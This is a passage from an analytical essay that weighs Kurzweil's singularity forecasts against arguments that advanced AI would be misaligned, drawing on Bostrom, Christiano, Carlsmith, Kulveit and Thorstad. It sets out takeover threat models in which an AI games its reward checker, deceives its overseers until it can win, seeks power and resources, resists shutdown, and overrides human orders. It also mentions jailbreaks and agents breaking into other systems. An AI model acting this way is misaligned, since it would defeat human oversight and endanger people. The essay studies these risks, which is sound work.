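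Kurzweil's reasoning resembles that of I. J. Good, whom he quotes. But Good's intelligence explosion begins when a new kind of machine arrives, whereas for Kurzweil the feedback loop has been running since the first cells. He wrote that machines that improve their own designs are "exactly what is predicted" by the formula for accelerating change. They continue the trend at the point where human brains would otherwise hold it back. He adds that people already redesign themselves through biotechnology, though far more slowly than machines will rewrite their own programs.

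Because of this view, Kurzweil does not expect any single machine to leave all the others behind. He expects intelligent machines to come from tens of thousands of projects, each making small improvements that pay for themselves. He ran a speech recognition company, and he recalled that its surviving competitors stayed close to one another in quality because any firm that fell behind went out of business.

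The trend and the thought experiment imply very different speeds. Kurzweil says that the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every ten years. At that pace, progress in 2045 would be some 23 times as fast as in 2000, and would not reach a century of progress per hour until almost 2200. He also says that the doubling time is getting shorter, which would bring the date forward. But if human thought has set the pace until now, replacing it with thought a million times faster ought to break the trend. Scientists who think a million times faster are part of Good's argument, and the charts of past computers provide little evidence for them.

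### Milestones, knees and S-curves

"Progress" is also much harder to measure than calculations per dollar. Kurzweil claims that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. He appears to count the first decade at twice that rate, the second at four times and so on, which adds up to 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly within each decade, the total is closer to 15,000. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess argues that this line of reasoning ends in absurdity. He starts from Kurzweil's statement that the world would make twenty years of progress in the fourteen years to 2014, and the same again in the next seven. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would be infinite in 2028. But if the rate doubles every decade, the later intervals shrink more slowly and their sum has no limit,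 so progress never becomes infinite.

A more serious question is what counts as a year of progress. Kurzweil relies on a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, that plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. Two billion years passed between the first life and the first complex cells, but only fourteen years between the personal computer and the Web. On logarithmic axes, the points fall close to a straight line.

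Anyone can make milestones appear to accelerate by choosing them selectively. Kurzweil responded by combining fifteen lists, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, which showed the same acceleration. He also cited the physicist Theodore Modis, who had grouped the events into 28 clusters and found the same pattern. This answers the charge that Kurzweil picked events to suit himself, but it does less to address a bias that all the lists might share. People remember more about recent times, so almost any list will have more entries near the end. The fifteen lists are also not fully independent, because Modis compiled two of them.

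If each milestone comes after a fixed fraction of the time remaining until the present, the points will lie on a straight line, and the events will crowd together without limit as they approach the date of the chart. Kevin Kelly credits Kurzweil in *The Technium* with showing that exponential progress extends well beyond computer chips, but he discussed this problem in his essay "The Singularity Is Always Near". He cited the blogger Kevin Drum, who had continued Kurzweil's line towards the present. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil called this extension "utterly invalid" because nobody can extend that kind of plot in that way. He is right, but this means that the milestone chart can only illustrate the past, and any forecast has to come from charts like the one of the 49 machines.

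Modis himself became one of Kurzweil's most persistent critics. In *The Singularity Myth* he calls *The Singularity Is Near* one of the most serious works on the subject, but says it lacks rigour in its definitions, data checking and treatment of uncertainty. His main argument, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), is that natural growth never stays exponential. It follows an S-curve, on which the rate of growth is proportional both to the amount already achieved and to the amount still to come. Early on, an S-curve is indistinguishable from an exponential. The difference starts to show when the process reaches 13% of its ceiling, by which point an exponential would be 15% higher.

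Kurzweil wrote that technology was approaching the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes noticeable and then explosive. Modis points out that an exponential has no knee, because where it seems to turn upwards depends on the scale of the graph. If the knee means the point where a trend begins to affect society seriously, he puts it at between 7% and 13% of the trend's final ceiling, using American oil production, Moore's law and world population as examples. Computing at that point could grow at most fourteen-fold before reaching its ceiling, which would be too little for a singularity.

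Kurzweil responds to the objection about the knee by arguing that absolute size matters even when the curve is smooth. He noted that only a few thousand scientists cared when the early Internet grew from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes, but the same eightfold growth from 10 million nodes changed the world. He agrees that exponential growth must end, but expects computing to take a couple of centuries to reach its physical limits. He also argues that new S-curves take over from old ones. Modis replies that a chain of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also flattens.

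Both men therefore expect a ceiling but disagree about how high it is. Modis's fourteen-fold rule is a poor way to estimate it. On Kurzweil's fitted curve, computing per dollar grew about eighty million times between 1960 and 2000, so the rule would have badly misled anyone who thought in 1960 that computers were starting to matter. Modis also thought Internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but more than nine in ten Americans now use it. These errors don't show that Kurzweil is right. A process at 1% of its ceiling differs from an exponential by only about 1%, so data on past growth can't reveal a distant limit.

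Modis later tried to settle the matter by checking for milestones. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he said that an exponential trend would have produced major milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. His own S-curve put the next one at around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. But someone who counts the smartphone or deep learning as a milestone would reach a different result, and milestones are not a good measure of the speed of change if experts can't agree whether a decade contained one.

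Limits to growth are more of a problem for Kurzweil's account than for Good's. In *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered*, Sotala (2007) replied that the objection that nothing grows forever applies mainly to accelerating change. An intelligence explosion could stop at some limit and still produce machines far more intelligent than people.

### Whether computing power measures intelligence

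The chart of 49 machines measures calculations rather than thought, so Kurzweil links the two by estimating the brain's capacity. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 20 million billion calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing in about 2023. From 2000 onwards he counted a simpler type of calculation, suited to neural networks, which he took to be at least a hundred times cheaper. This made his predicted dates about six years earlier.

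Because growth is so fast, errors in this estimate make little difference. Kurzweil calculated that if the brain does a thousand times more computing than he thought, machines will match it about nine years later than he predicted, and if it does a billion times more, about 24 years later. This is a good reply to the objection that neurons are more complicated than he assumes, but only if growth continues as he projects.

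Faster hardware does not answer critics who say that the hard part is software. Kurzweil accepted that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient", and that without the right methods a computer would be "an extremely fast calculator". He thought researchers would get the software mainly by scanning the brain and copying how its regions work. He argued that this is manageable because the brain's design has to fit into the genome, which compresses to about 23 million bytes, much less than a word processor. But the size of a design is a weak guide to how hard it is to work out. A short program can take decades to find, and the genome builds a brain only with the help of a living cell and years of experience.

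The other route he described in 2001, training large neural networks and having them read the world's literature, is much closer to what AI companies later did. Their success supports his belief that computing power makes intelligence possible, since similar methods became far more capable as companies used more computing power. But the charts don't show how much intelligence a given amount of computing produces. If each tenfold increase in computing adds about the same amount of ability, exponential growth in computing produces only linear growth in ability.

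Kurzweil tried to measure progress in software directly, using speech recognition as an example. Between 1985 and 2000, the price of a program fell from $5,000 to $50 and its vocabulary grew from 1,000 words to 100,000. Both trends are exponential, but he rated accuracy, the quality closest to intelligence, only as "poor", "fair" or "good".

He has also misjudged what follows from cheap computing. In January 2001 he used the law to argue that share prices ought to triple. Four years later, in *The Six Epochs*, he wrote that investors in the Internet boom of 1997 to 2000 had pushed prices far above what even exponential growth could justify. The Internet itself had grown smoothly throughout. He was right about the technology but wrong about its consequences, and forecasting intelligence also requires inferring consequences from a technological trend.

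### Merger as the answer to danger

Kurzweil expects people to take part in this growth. The combined computing capacity of human brains is fixed, while that of machines keeps doubling. In 2001 he proposed to close the gap with nanobots, robots the size of blood cells that would travel through the brain's capillaries and connect neurons to computers. Machine intelligence inside the brain would grow with the rest of the technology, so a person's thinking would become less and less biological. In 2024 he expected brain-computer interfaces to start adding to people's thinking in the 2030s, and most of their thinking to be non-biological by the end of that decade.

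"Future machines will be human," Kurzweil also wrote, "even if they are not biological." In his view, the defining quality of people is that they try to go beyond their limits, and machines that descend from human civilisation carry this on. He can therefore claim in the 2001 essay both that progress "will literally get out of our control", with people losing the illusion that they can pull the plug, and that civilisation "will remain human". On this account, people who stay as they are lose control to a civilisation that is human by descent.

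For those who decline to merge, Kurzweil predicts "transcendent servants" that meet all their needs with a tiny part of their powers. He defends this in an imaginary conversation at the end of the 2005 chapter. Molly, a woman from 2004, worries that superhuman minds will want her atoms. He tells her that the whole biosphere contains less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system, so the machines would give up very little by preserving it, and that people preserve the rain forest for similar reasons. Molly replies that people are not doing very well with the rain forest. Kurzweil's argument is sound, but it only helps if the machines put some value on human beings, and he simply expects that they will.

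Most of the dangers Kurzweil discussed in 2001 came from technologies other than AI, such as engineered viruses and nanobots that copy themselves out of control. He wanted narrow bans and strong defences, and opposed the computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal to give up whole fields of research. His model was defensive software, which had kept computer viruses in check.

That model fails for AI, as Kurzweil (2006) explained, because a defence has to be more intelligent than the threat. Nanobots can protect people from viruses, and intelligent machines can protect them from nanobots, but nothing can protect them from a hostile machine more intelligent than they are. In that case, he said, "there is really not much you can do about it". He also described an AI that improves its own design in a closed and possibly very rapid loop, so the danger he pictured was Good's event rather than his own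 smooth trend.

His solution was to ensure that civilisation embodies openness, democracy and its other best values, so that the intelligence growing out of it will share them. He admitted this was not foolproof but called it the best people can do. He had made the same case in the book a year earlier, arguing that AI will be embedded in human bodies and brains, so "it will reflect our values because it will be us".

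In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Bill Hibbard (2005), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected that the book's section on dangers gave detailed scenarios for genetic engineering and nanobots but none for AI. To the claim that AI will be "us", he answered "But which of us?", and expected the rich and powerful to come first. He added that people also build and control nuclear weapons, and nobody thinks an open market is the best way to manage those. Kurzweil had written that "no purely technical strategy" would work against dangerous AI, because a greater intelligence will always get around the measures of a lesser one. Hibbard replied that designers could build the greater intelligence so that it did not want to get around them.

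By 2024 Kurzweil had moved somewhat closer to Hibbard's position. In *The Promise and Peril of AI* (2024), adapted from his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he urged people to work on making AI "safe and aligned with humanity's wellbeing". He praised the principles from a 2017 conference he had attended at Asilomar, California, and warned that an arms race could lead countries to neglect alignment. He wrote that people won't fully understand a superintelligence's decisions even if it explains them, just as the best Go player could not fully follow a program far above human level. He therefore saw promise in "eliciting latent knowledge", research on getting an AI to report everything relevant that it knows, not just what it thinks people want to hear.

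In 2024 Kurzweil gave his older argument a new form, saying that AI will reflect human values because it comes out of an economy in which every step towards superintelligence has to win market acceptance. Buyers do push companies to make useful products, but they can only reward the behaviour they see, and a system that tells people what they want to hear will sell well. The market pressure he relies on would therefore encourage the growing risk that he hopes latent-knowledge research will reduce.

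His timetable is also a problem for the claim that AI "will be us". He expects human-level AI around 2029 but brain-computer interfaces only in the 2030s, so for some years the machines would be at least as capable as people and still separate from them. During that time, the machines' goals would depend on how well their makers had aligned them. Kurzweil thinks better government and continued moral progress are the most important protection. He recalls that when he was growing up, most people around him thought nuclear war was almost inevitable, and he describes himself as "cautiously optimistic".

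## The argument that AGI would be misaligned, and how much of it needs a singularity

Kurzweil expects machines to share human values because they will grow out of human civilisation. People who fear misaligned AGI think that a machine could grow out of human civilisation and understand it very well, yet have different values. In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) disputed the assumption that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. Bostrom (2012) formulated the theses of orthogonality and instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth.

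Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), so a superintelligence need not care about people. This does not depend on an intelligence explosion.
2. Very different goals give a capable agent reasons to gain resources, stay in operation and keep its goals as they are (instrumental convergence), and people may get in the way. This does not depend on an explosion either.
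3. Developers can't reliably give a trained system the goals they intend. This is true at any speed, though an explosion would make it worse.
4. At some point misaligned AI will be so far ahead that people can't stop it. If the lead belongs to a single system, this more or less requires an explosion. If it belongs to AI systems as a group, it does not.
5. Developers get only one chance, because they can't correct a failure once AI is that far ahead. An explosion makes this much more likely, but it could be true without one.
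6. AI that is able to take over will therefore probably do so, and people will die or permanently lose control.

To see how the steps fit together, suppose a company trains a system to prove theorems and rewards it each time a checking program accepts its proof. The system becomes a superb mathematician without coming to care about anything else. More computers would let it prove more theorems, and it would prove none if somebody switched it off, so it has reasons to acquire computers and to stay on. The company wanted it to advance mathematics, but it learned to seek the checker's acceptance, which it could also get with endless trivial theorems. As long as the staff can catch it and retrain it, it does what they want. Once it can outwit them, it takes over as many computers as it can and fills them with trivial proofs, and by then nobody can retrain it.

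Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, similarly speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might turn the Earth into computers to help it. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*) without turning the Earth into computers. This counts against the careless version of the argument, in which any machine with a hard enough goal takes everything it can. It has less force against the full version, which concerns systems that could win a contest with people.

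### What a machine could want

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A search for the best plan works the same way whatever the plan is for, so a machine could devote superhuman skill to making paperclips or counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows for small exceptions, such as a very simple system that might be unable to hold a complicated goal, or a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid and might not stay intelligent for long.

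Some philosophers think that a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them. Bostrom doesn't need to deny this. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about future suffering if it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. The man may be irrational, but he can still plan very well. A machine might likewise lack whatever it takes to respond to moral truths and still be better than anyone at achieving its goals.

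This defence is hard to fault, but only because Bostrom defines intelligence so narrowly, and its conclusion is modest. He says in a note that orthogonality concerns which combinations are logically possible, not which are easy to build. The commentary *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) likewise notes that Bostrom supposes a superintelligent AI *could be* programmed with stable, overwhelming final goals. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower thesis and argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goal are physically possible. These arguments refute Yudkowsky's early belief that a superintelligence would have to be good, but they don't establish how likely a bad one is.

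Instrumental convergence makes a bad outcome more likely, because it means a goal can be dangerous without being hostile. Bostrom's list of things that almost any agent would find useful includes survival, unchanged final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Omohundro had called the tendency to pursue such things a "drive", a word Bostrom disliked because it suggests an urge. He points out that people have no drive to fill in their tax returns, but most do because not doing so would get in the way of other things they want.

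The thesis also has limits. Bostrom argues that an agent will usually protect its goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. But he lists cases where an agent might change them, for example to convince others that it will keep a bargain. An agent's reasons to seek power may also be too weak to act on. If the theorem prover's task ends on Friday, it has little use for a power station that would take a month to seize. If the staff are watching it closely, an attempt to grab more computers will probably get it shut down. A system's reasons to seek power become stronger as it becomes more capable and as its goals extend further into the future, but they don't depend on whether it took thirty days or thirty years to become that capable.

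Instrumental convergence bears on whether an intelligence explosion would happen. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to make itself more intelligent, which could start the process that Good described. But it also has a reason to keep its goals. If it hasn't solved the alignment problem for an improved version of itself, and so can't be sure that version would share its goals, it has a reason not to make the improvement.

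Both theses assume that an intelligent machine has goals. In Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a critic at Utrecht University disputes Omohundro's picture of AI programs as goal-seeking systems for which the end always justifies the means. That picture leaves out programs like those that play chess. A chess program searches through moves on a board, and nothing in the search represents its power supply or the people who might switch it off, so it will never think of taking over a power station, however well it plays. On this view, intelligence is a collection of skills, and a machine can have them without wanting anything in particular.

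The objection is right about chess programs, so we cannot infer dangerous goals from intelligence alone. But companies are deliberately building agents, because customers will pay for a system that finishes a job by itself. An agent that works on computers can find plans that involve other people's computers, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes agency an explicit assumption in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). His argument applies only to systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. The systems must also make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Anyone who thinks companies will not build such systems can reject the argument on that ground.

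### What training produces

Modern developers adjust billions of numbers until a system's behaviour scores well, rather than writing goals into it, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI systems as grown, not crafted. But many different goals can produce the same behaviour. The theorem prover would get the same score in training whether its goal was to advance mathematics, get proofs accepted or please the staff. The difference would appear only in a new situation, such as one where it could tamper with the checker.

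Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food. People ended up liking sweet things, and then invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. This would have been hard to predict from what natural selection favoured alone. The comparison is useful but makes developers look more helpless than they are. Unlike evolution, a company can test its model, change the training and try again, provided the tests reveal the problem.

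Paul Christiano is less certain than Yudkowsky that training will go wrong. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, and contributed to the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) worried that training would produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would score well, because doing what the trainers want is a good way to gain influence. He thought this could happen because many goals lead to seeking influence, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. But he noted that training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to play along for other reasons. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that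 they would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

Language models have strengthened the case for optimism. In 2012 Bostrom wrote that an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That was reasonable when people expected programmers to write the goals by hand. But companies now begin by training a model to predict huge amounts of human writing, which it can't do well without some grasp of what people mean by honesty, cruelty or a promise. This may make the intended goal easier to instil, because the model already has the concepts and later training may only need to point it towards the right ones. Most developers today would probably find it easier to produce a polite assistant than an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

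One reply is that understanding values is different from holding them. A successful con artist understands honesty well, and a model has to understand cruelty to predict what the villain of a novel will do next. Another is that companies don't train models only on human writing. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, points out that they now train agents to get as much reward as they can. He says this could lead agents to undermine human control, seek resources and cover their tracks, and that recent incidents suggest the danger is more than theoretical.

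In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil argued about how later AIs would treat humans once the AIs were far more numerous and capable. One of their main disagreements was over whether it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice.

Evidence from language models seriously weakens the version of the argument that says training would almost certainly produce a bad goal because almost all possible goals are bad. Training on human writing is nothing like picking a goal at random, so counting possible goals tells us little about the odds. The evidence doesn't undermine the claim that developers can't be confident which goals they have produced. That claim is enough to establish a serious risk, but not that everyone would die.

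An intelligence explosion would make this uncertainty worse. AI systems would invent new ways to train other AI systems, perhaps within months, and the new methods might rely much less on human writing. Experience with today's models would then be less useful for predicting how their successors will behave. But the basic problem, that good behaviour in training is compatible with many goals, arises however slowly AI improves.

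### How speed removes the chance to correct mistakes

A misaligned system is a nuisance if people can switch it off. The argument that it would cause a catastrophe also requires AI to gain a decisive lead, and the speed of AI progress begins to matter a great deal at this step.

Suppose one company is three months ahead of its rivals. If AI's capability, on some measure, doubles every year, the company's best system will be about 19% better than theirs. If capability doubles every week, three months will allow thirteen doublings, and the system will be about 8,000 times better. In the slow case, other AI systems of similar ability could help people detect and resist a system that misbehaved. In the fast case, no comparable system would be available to help.

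AI systems could still collectively overtake people even if no single system overtook the rest. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees". He said people would by then have created a collective system much more powerful than humans, which could stop them from undoing what they had done. Competing AIs would protect people only if enough of them were on people's side, but systems trained by similar methods might all have similar faults.

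The claim that developers get only one chance also depends heavily on speed. Engineers normally learn from failure. When a bridge falls down, they build the next one differently. Yudkowsky argues that this works with AI only below a certain level of ability, because above it the first bad failure kills the people who would have learned from it. Experiments on weaker systems may also be misleading, because a weak system is never in a position to take over successfully.

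In a slow takeoff, developers can at least learn from successive models. If companies release a new model every three months and the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence takes three years, they can study twelve generations, each fairly similar to the one before, but if it takes three weeks, they may not get to study any. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, illustrates the difference with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Today a company that discovers a jailbreak can fix it in its next model. In a fast takeoff, the company might have to prevent every possible jailbreak in advance, since the system could become too powerful to modify before anyone had a fix ready.

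The same goes for the theorem prover. With years to spare, the company would notice the trivial theorems and change the reward. It might then catch the system exploiting a bug in the checker, and change the reward again. Any of these corrections might fail or teach the system to hide its aims better, but the company would know it had a problem. In a fast takeoff, the system could go from exploiting the checker to controlling data centres before anybody had investigated the first complaint.

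Gradual progress doesn't guarantee a second chance. Yudkowsky argues that a system able to hide 95% of its activity will behave well, because it would be caught if it didn't, while a system confident of hiding everything may not. A small increase in ability could therefore produce a large and sudden change in behaviour. This is a good reason not to assume that a well-behaved model's successors will behave well too. But a slow takeoff would involve many systems, and some would probably overestimate what they could get away with. People would see those attempts and could learn from them if they chose to.

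### Failure without an explosion

Christiano made the best-known case for expecting trouble even if there is no explosion. For many years he expected a "slow" takeoff, in an unusual sense of the word. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, quotes his definition of it as a takeoff in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

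A four-year doubling requires growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% today, which doubles the economy in 23 years. Bostrom's 2014 classification reserved "slow" for takeoffs that last decades or centuries, so he would have called Christiano's version "moderate". The prediction does follow a historical pattern, however. AI Impacts looked for times when world output had doubled in some number of years without first doubling in a period four times as long, and found them only before 3000 BC. Christiano was in effect predicting that this pattern, about five thousand years old, would continue at speeds nobody has lived through. The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this sort of progress to the side of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

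In *What failure looks like*, Christiano described two ways in which people could lose control during such a takeoff. The first arises because trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true, and easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime. As AI gets better at hitting measurable targets, companies, police forces and governments will rely on it more, and the gap between those targets and what people want will widen. For example, investors might own increasingly profitable companies while their AI advisers misled them into thinking they were influencing the world.

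In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", people would try to fix this by choosing better targets. He thinks this would work for a while, until the system became too complicated for humans to reason about and they had to leave the repairs to AI that was also trained on measurable targets. Nobody would be able to say exactly when things had gone wrong, and a country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

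Mathematics offers a small example of how a measurable target can differ from the real goal. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A program can verify a proof of either length, but it is much harder to measure whether any mathematician understands why the hypothesis is true. In this case somebody cared enough about understanding to shorten the proof, and AI made that easier. Christiano's account depends on such efforts falling further and further behind. He gives reasons why this might happen but doesn't show that it must. He also concedes that people at the time would have real arguments over whether AI's purposes were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

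The other failure in Christiano's account is more abrupt. Influence-seeking systems behave well and make themselves useful until society depends on them so much that it could not recover if many failed at once. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack then sets off a chain of failures, and the systems no longer have a reason to cooperate. Alternatively, without any visible catastrophe, military leaders give an order one day and their automated forces ignore it. He called the violent version "going out with a bang".

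In this second story, people still have only one chance, because after some point they can't recover. But no one machine has to get far ahead of the others, and the danger builds up over years in full view. Christiano was "scared even if we have several years", and he said that fast progress would make both failures worse. He said a very fast takeoff would look more like the usual picture of a sudden AI takeover, with the same basic problems arising inside one laboratory.

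Jan Kulveit and colleagues went further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that people could lose control even if no AI system ever seeks power. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. These needs give institutions a reason to look after people. If AI can do the same jobs better or more cheaply, that reason weakens, and a loss in one area makes it harder to resist losses in the others. For instance, people who no longer earn much will have less influence over governments, which makes them less likely to get laws that protect their incomes.

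This argument doesn't rely on orthogonality or instrumental convergence. Each AI system could do exactly what its owner asked, and the problem would be what the owners had reason to ask for. Many governments that live on oil revenue are less answerable to their citizens than governments that depend on taxes, which is some evidence for the mechanism. But Norway has plenty of oil and is still a democracy, so people who set up strong institutions early enough may be able to keep them.

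People could also lose influence without losing it permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, break the path to permanent loss into steps: people hand authority to AI, their own agency erodes, they lose any realistic means of getting it back, and the loss becomes permanent. They stress that delegation alone is not enough, because people may still be able to replace the systems or change the rules. They also treat extinction as a separate claim that needs its own argument, since people live in many places and circumstances. Accounts without an intelligence explosion generally support disempowerment better than extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion that everyone dies also requires a machine that either aims to kill people or uses up what they need to live.

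### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith tried to quantify the argument without assuming any particular speed of AI progress. He broke it into six premises about what would happen by 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build capable, planning AI that understands power | 65% |
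| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build versions that never seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

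Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. None of the six premises mentions an intelligence explosion, though someone who expected one would probably assign the fifth a higher probability, since there would be less time to stop the damage from spreading.

The result is sensitive to modest changes in the estimates. AI agents now do research-level mathematics, and companies are selling them as fast as they can, so a reader might treat the first two premises as settled. Carlsmith's other figures would then give about 10%. Raising the third, fourth and fifth estimates to 80% each, while keeping his original figures for the rest, gives 25%. Long chains of probabilities also tend to produce low totals if people forget that each estimate should assume that all the previous steps have happened. For example, in a world where AI has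 just done a trillion dollars' worth of damage by seeking power, the efforts to make it safe have already failed badly. The calculation is most useful for finding out where two people disagree. Yudkowsky would probably disagree with Carlsmith about the third and fifth premises.

### Christiano's warning of September 2026

Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. In a statement on 9 September, he wrote that there was now a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said that these numbers were his own beliefs and did not come from a model. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) described him as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff.

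He was now worried about a fast one, driven by recursive self-improvement once AI can do all AI research. He called the evidence very uncertain but thought the feedback might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. In that case, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the nine years or so since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He thought the result would be superintelligence and that, unless alignment had become much more robust, people would permanently lose control of it and "most people could die."

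In November, Paul Christiano told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that he was speaking as a private citizen and pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results AI had produced in about a month. The change from his September estimate of 4% may be smaller than the headline suggests, because 4% is closer in ratio to 10% than to 1% and so fits the same description. He added that the risk would be significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

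Christiano hasn't abandoned the account he gave in 2019, when he already thought that fast progress would make both kinds of failure worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is close to the one he might have described in 2016. Christiano now thinks the danger could arrive sooner and more suddenly. He feared misaligned AI when he expected a gradual takeoff, and he fears it more now that he takes an explosion seriously. This is consistent with an explosion adding to the risk without being its source.

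### Four possible combinations

Whether there will be a singularity and whether AI will be disastrously misaligned are therefore separate questions. People have defended all four combinations of answers.

| | Good or manageable outcome | Disastrous misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity | Kurzweil | Yudkowsky and Soares |
| No intelligence explosion needed | Critics of both accounts | Christiano in 2019, Carlsmith, Kulveit and colleagues |

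Neither thesis entails the other. Kurzweil predicts a singularity in which machines share human values, and Christiano's 2019 account describes misaligned AI without an intelligence explosion. Both accounts are coherent, although Kurzweil's reasons for expecting those values are weak.

The table simplifies some of these positions. Kurzweil's singularity is a smooth curve, so he and Yudkowsky are not predicting quite the same event. Carlsmith doesn't rule out an explosion, but he doesn't rely on one. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the AI systems may all be aligned with their owners while society as a whole stops serving people. Some people have also changed their views. I. J. Good crossed the top row between 1965 and 1998, and Christiano has moved some way from the bottom right towards the top right.

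The two questions are still connected, because an explosion makes misalignment harder to detect and correct. But someone convinced that self-improvement will fade out should only worry less about a sudden takeover by a single machine. They have no new reason to think that training produces the intended goals, or that institutions will go on serving people they don't need. Good alignment would also be little evidence of how fast AI will improve. Critics who reject both accounts therefore need an argument against each, and a good argument against the singularity may leave most of the case for misalignment unanswered.

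## Critics who reject both accounts

Some critics think both accounts make the same mistake. In the strongest version of this objection, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow enormously inside computers and gives its owner power over almost everything else. The two men disagree mainly about what that power would do. If intelligence doesn't grow like that, or doesn't bring that kind of power, there is little reason to expect either the paradise or the catastrophe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor complain that utopian and dystopian visions both treat AI as "akin to a separate species", a line quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

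### Thorstad on growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim about growth. He grants that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that AI may come close to the human level, but he doubts that self-improving AI would then become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it was hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years, and even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Many believers expect much faster growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

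Thorstad argues that such an unusual claim starts with a low probability, so it needs strong evidence. Showing that the growth is physically possible isn't enough. He then gives four reasons to expect growth to slow down:

1. Good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs, after adjusting for inflation, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. AI researchers would have to fish in the same pond.
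2. One bottleneck can hold up everything else. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process runs only ten times faster.
3. Resources and the laws of physics impose limits. The best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
4. Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each case, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

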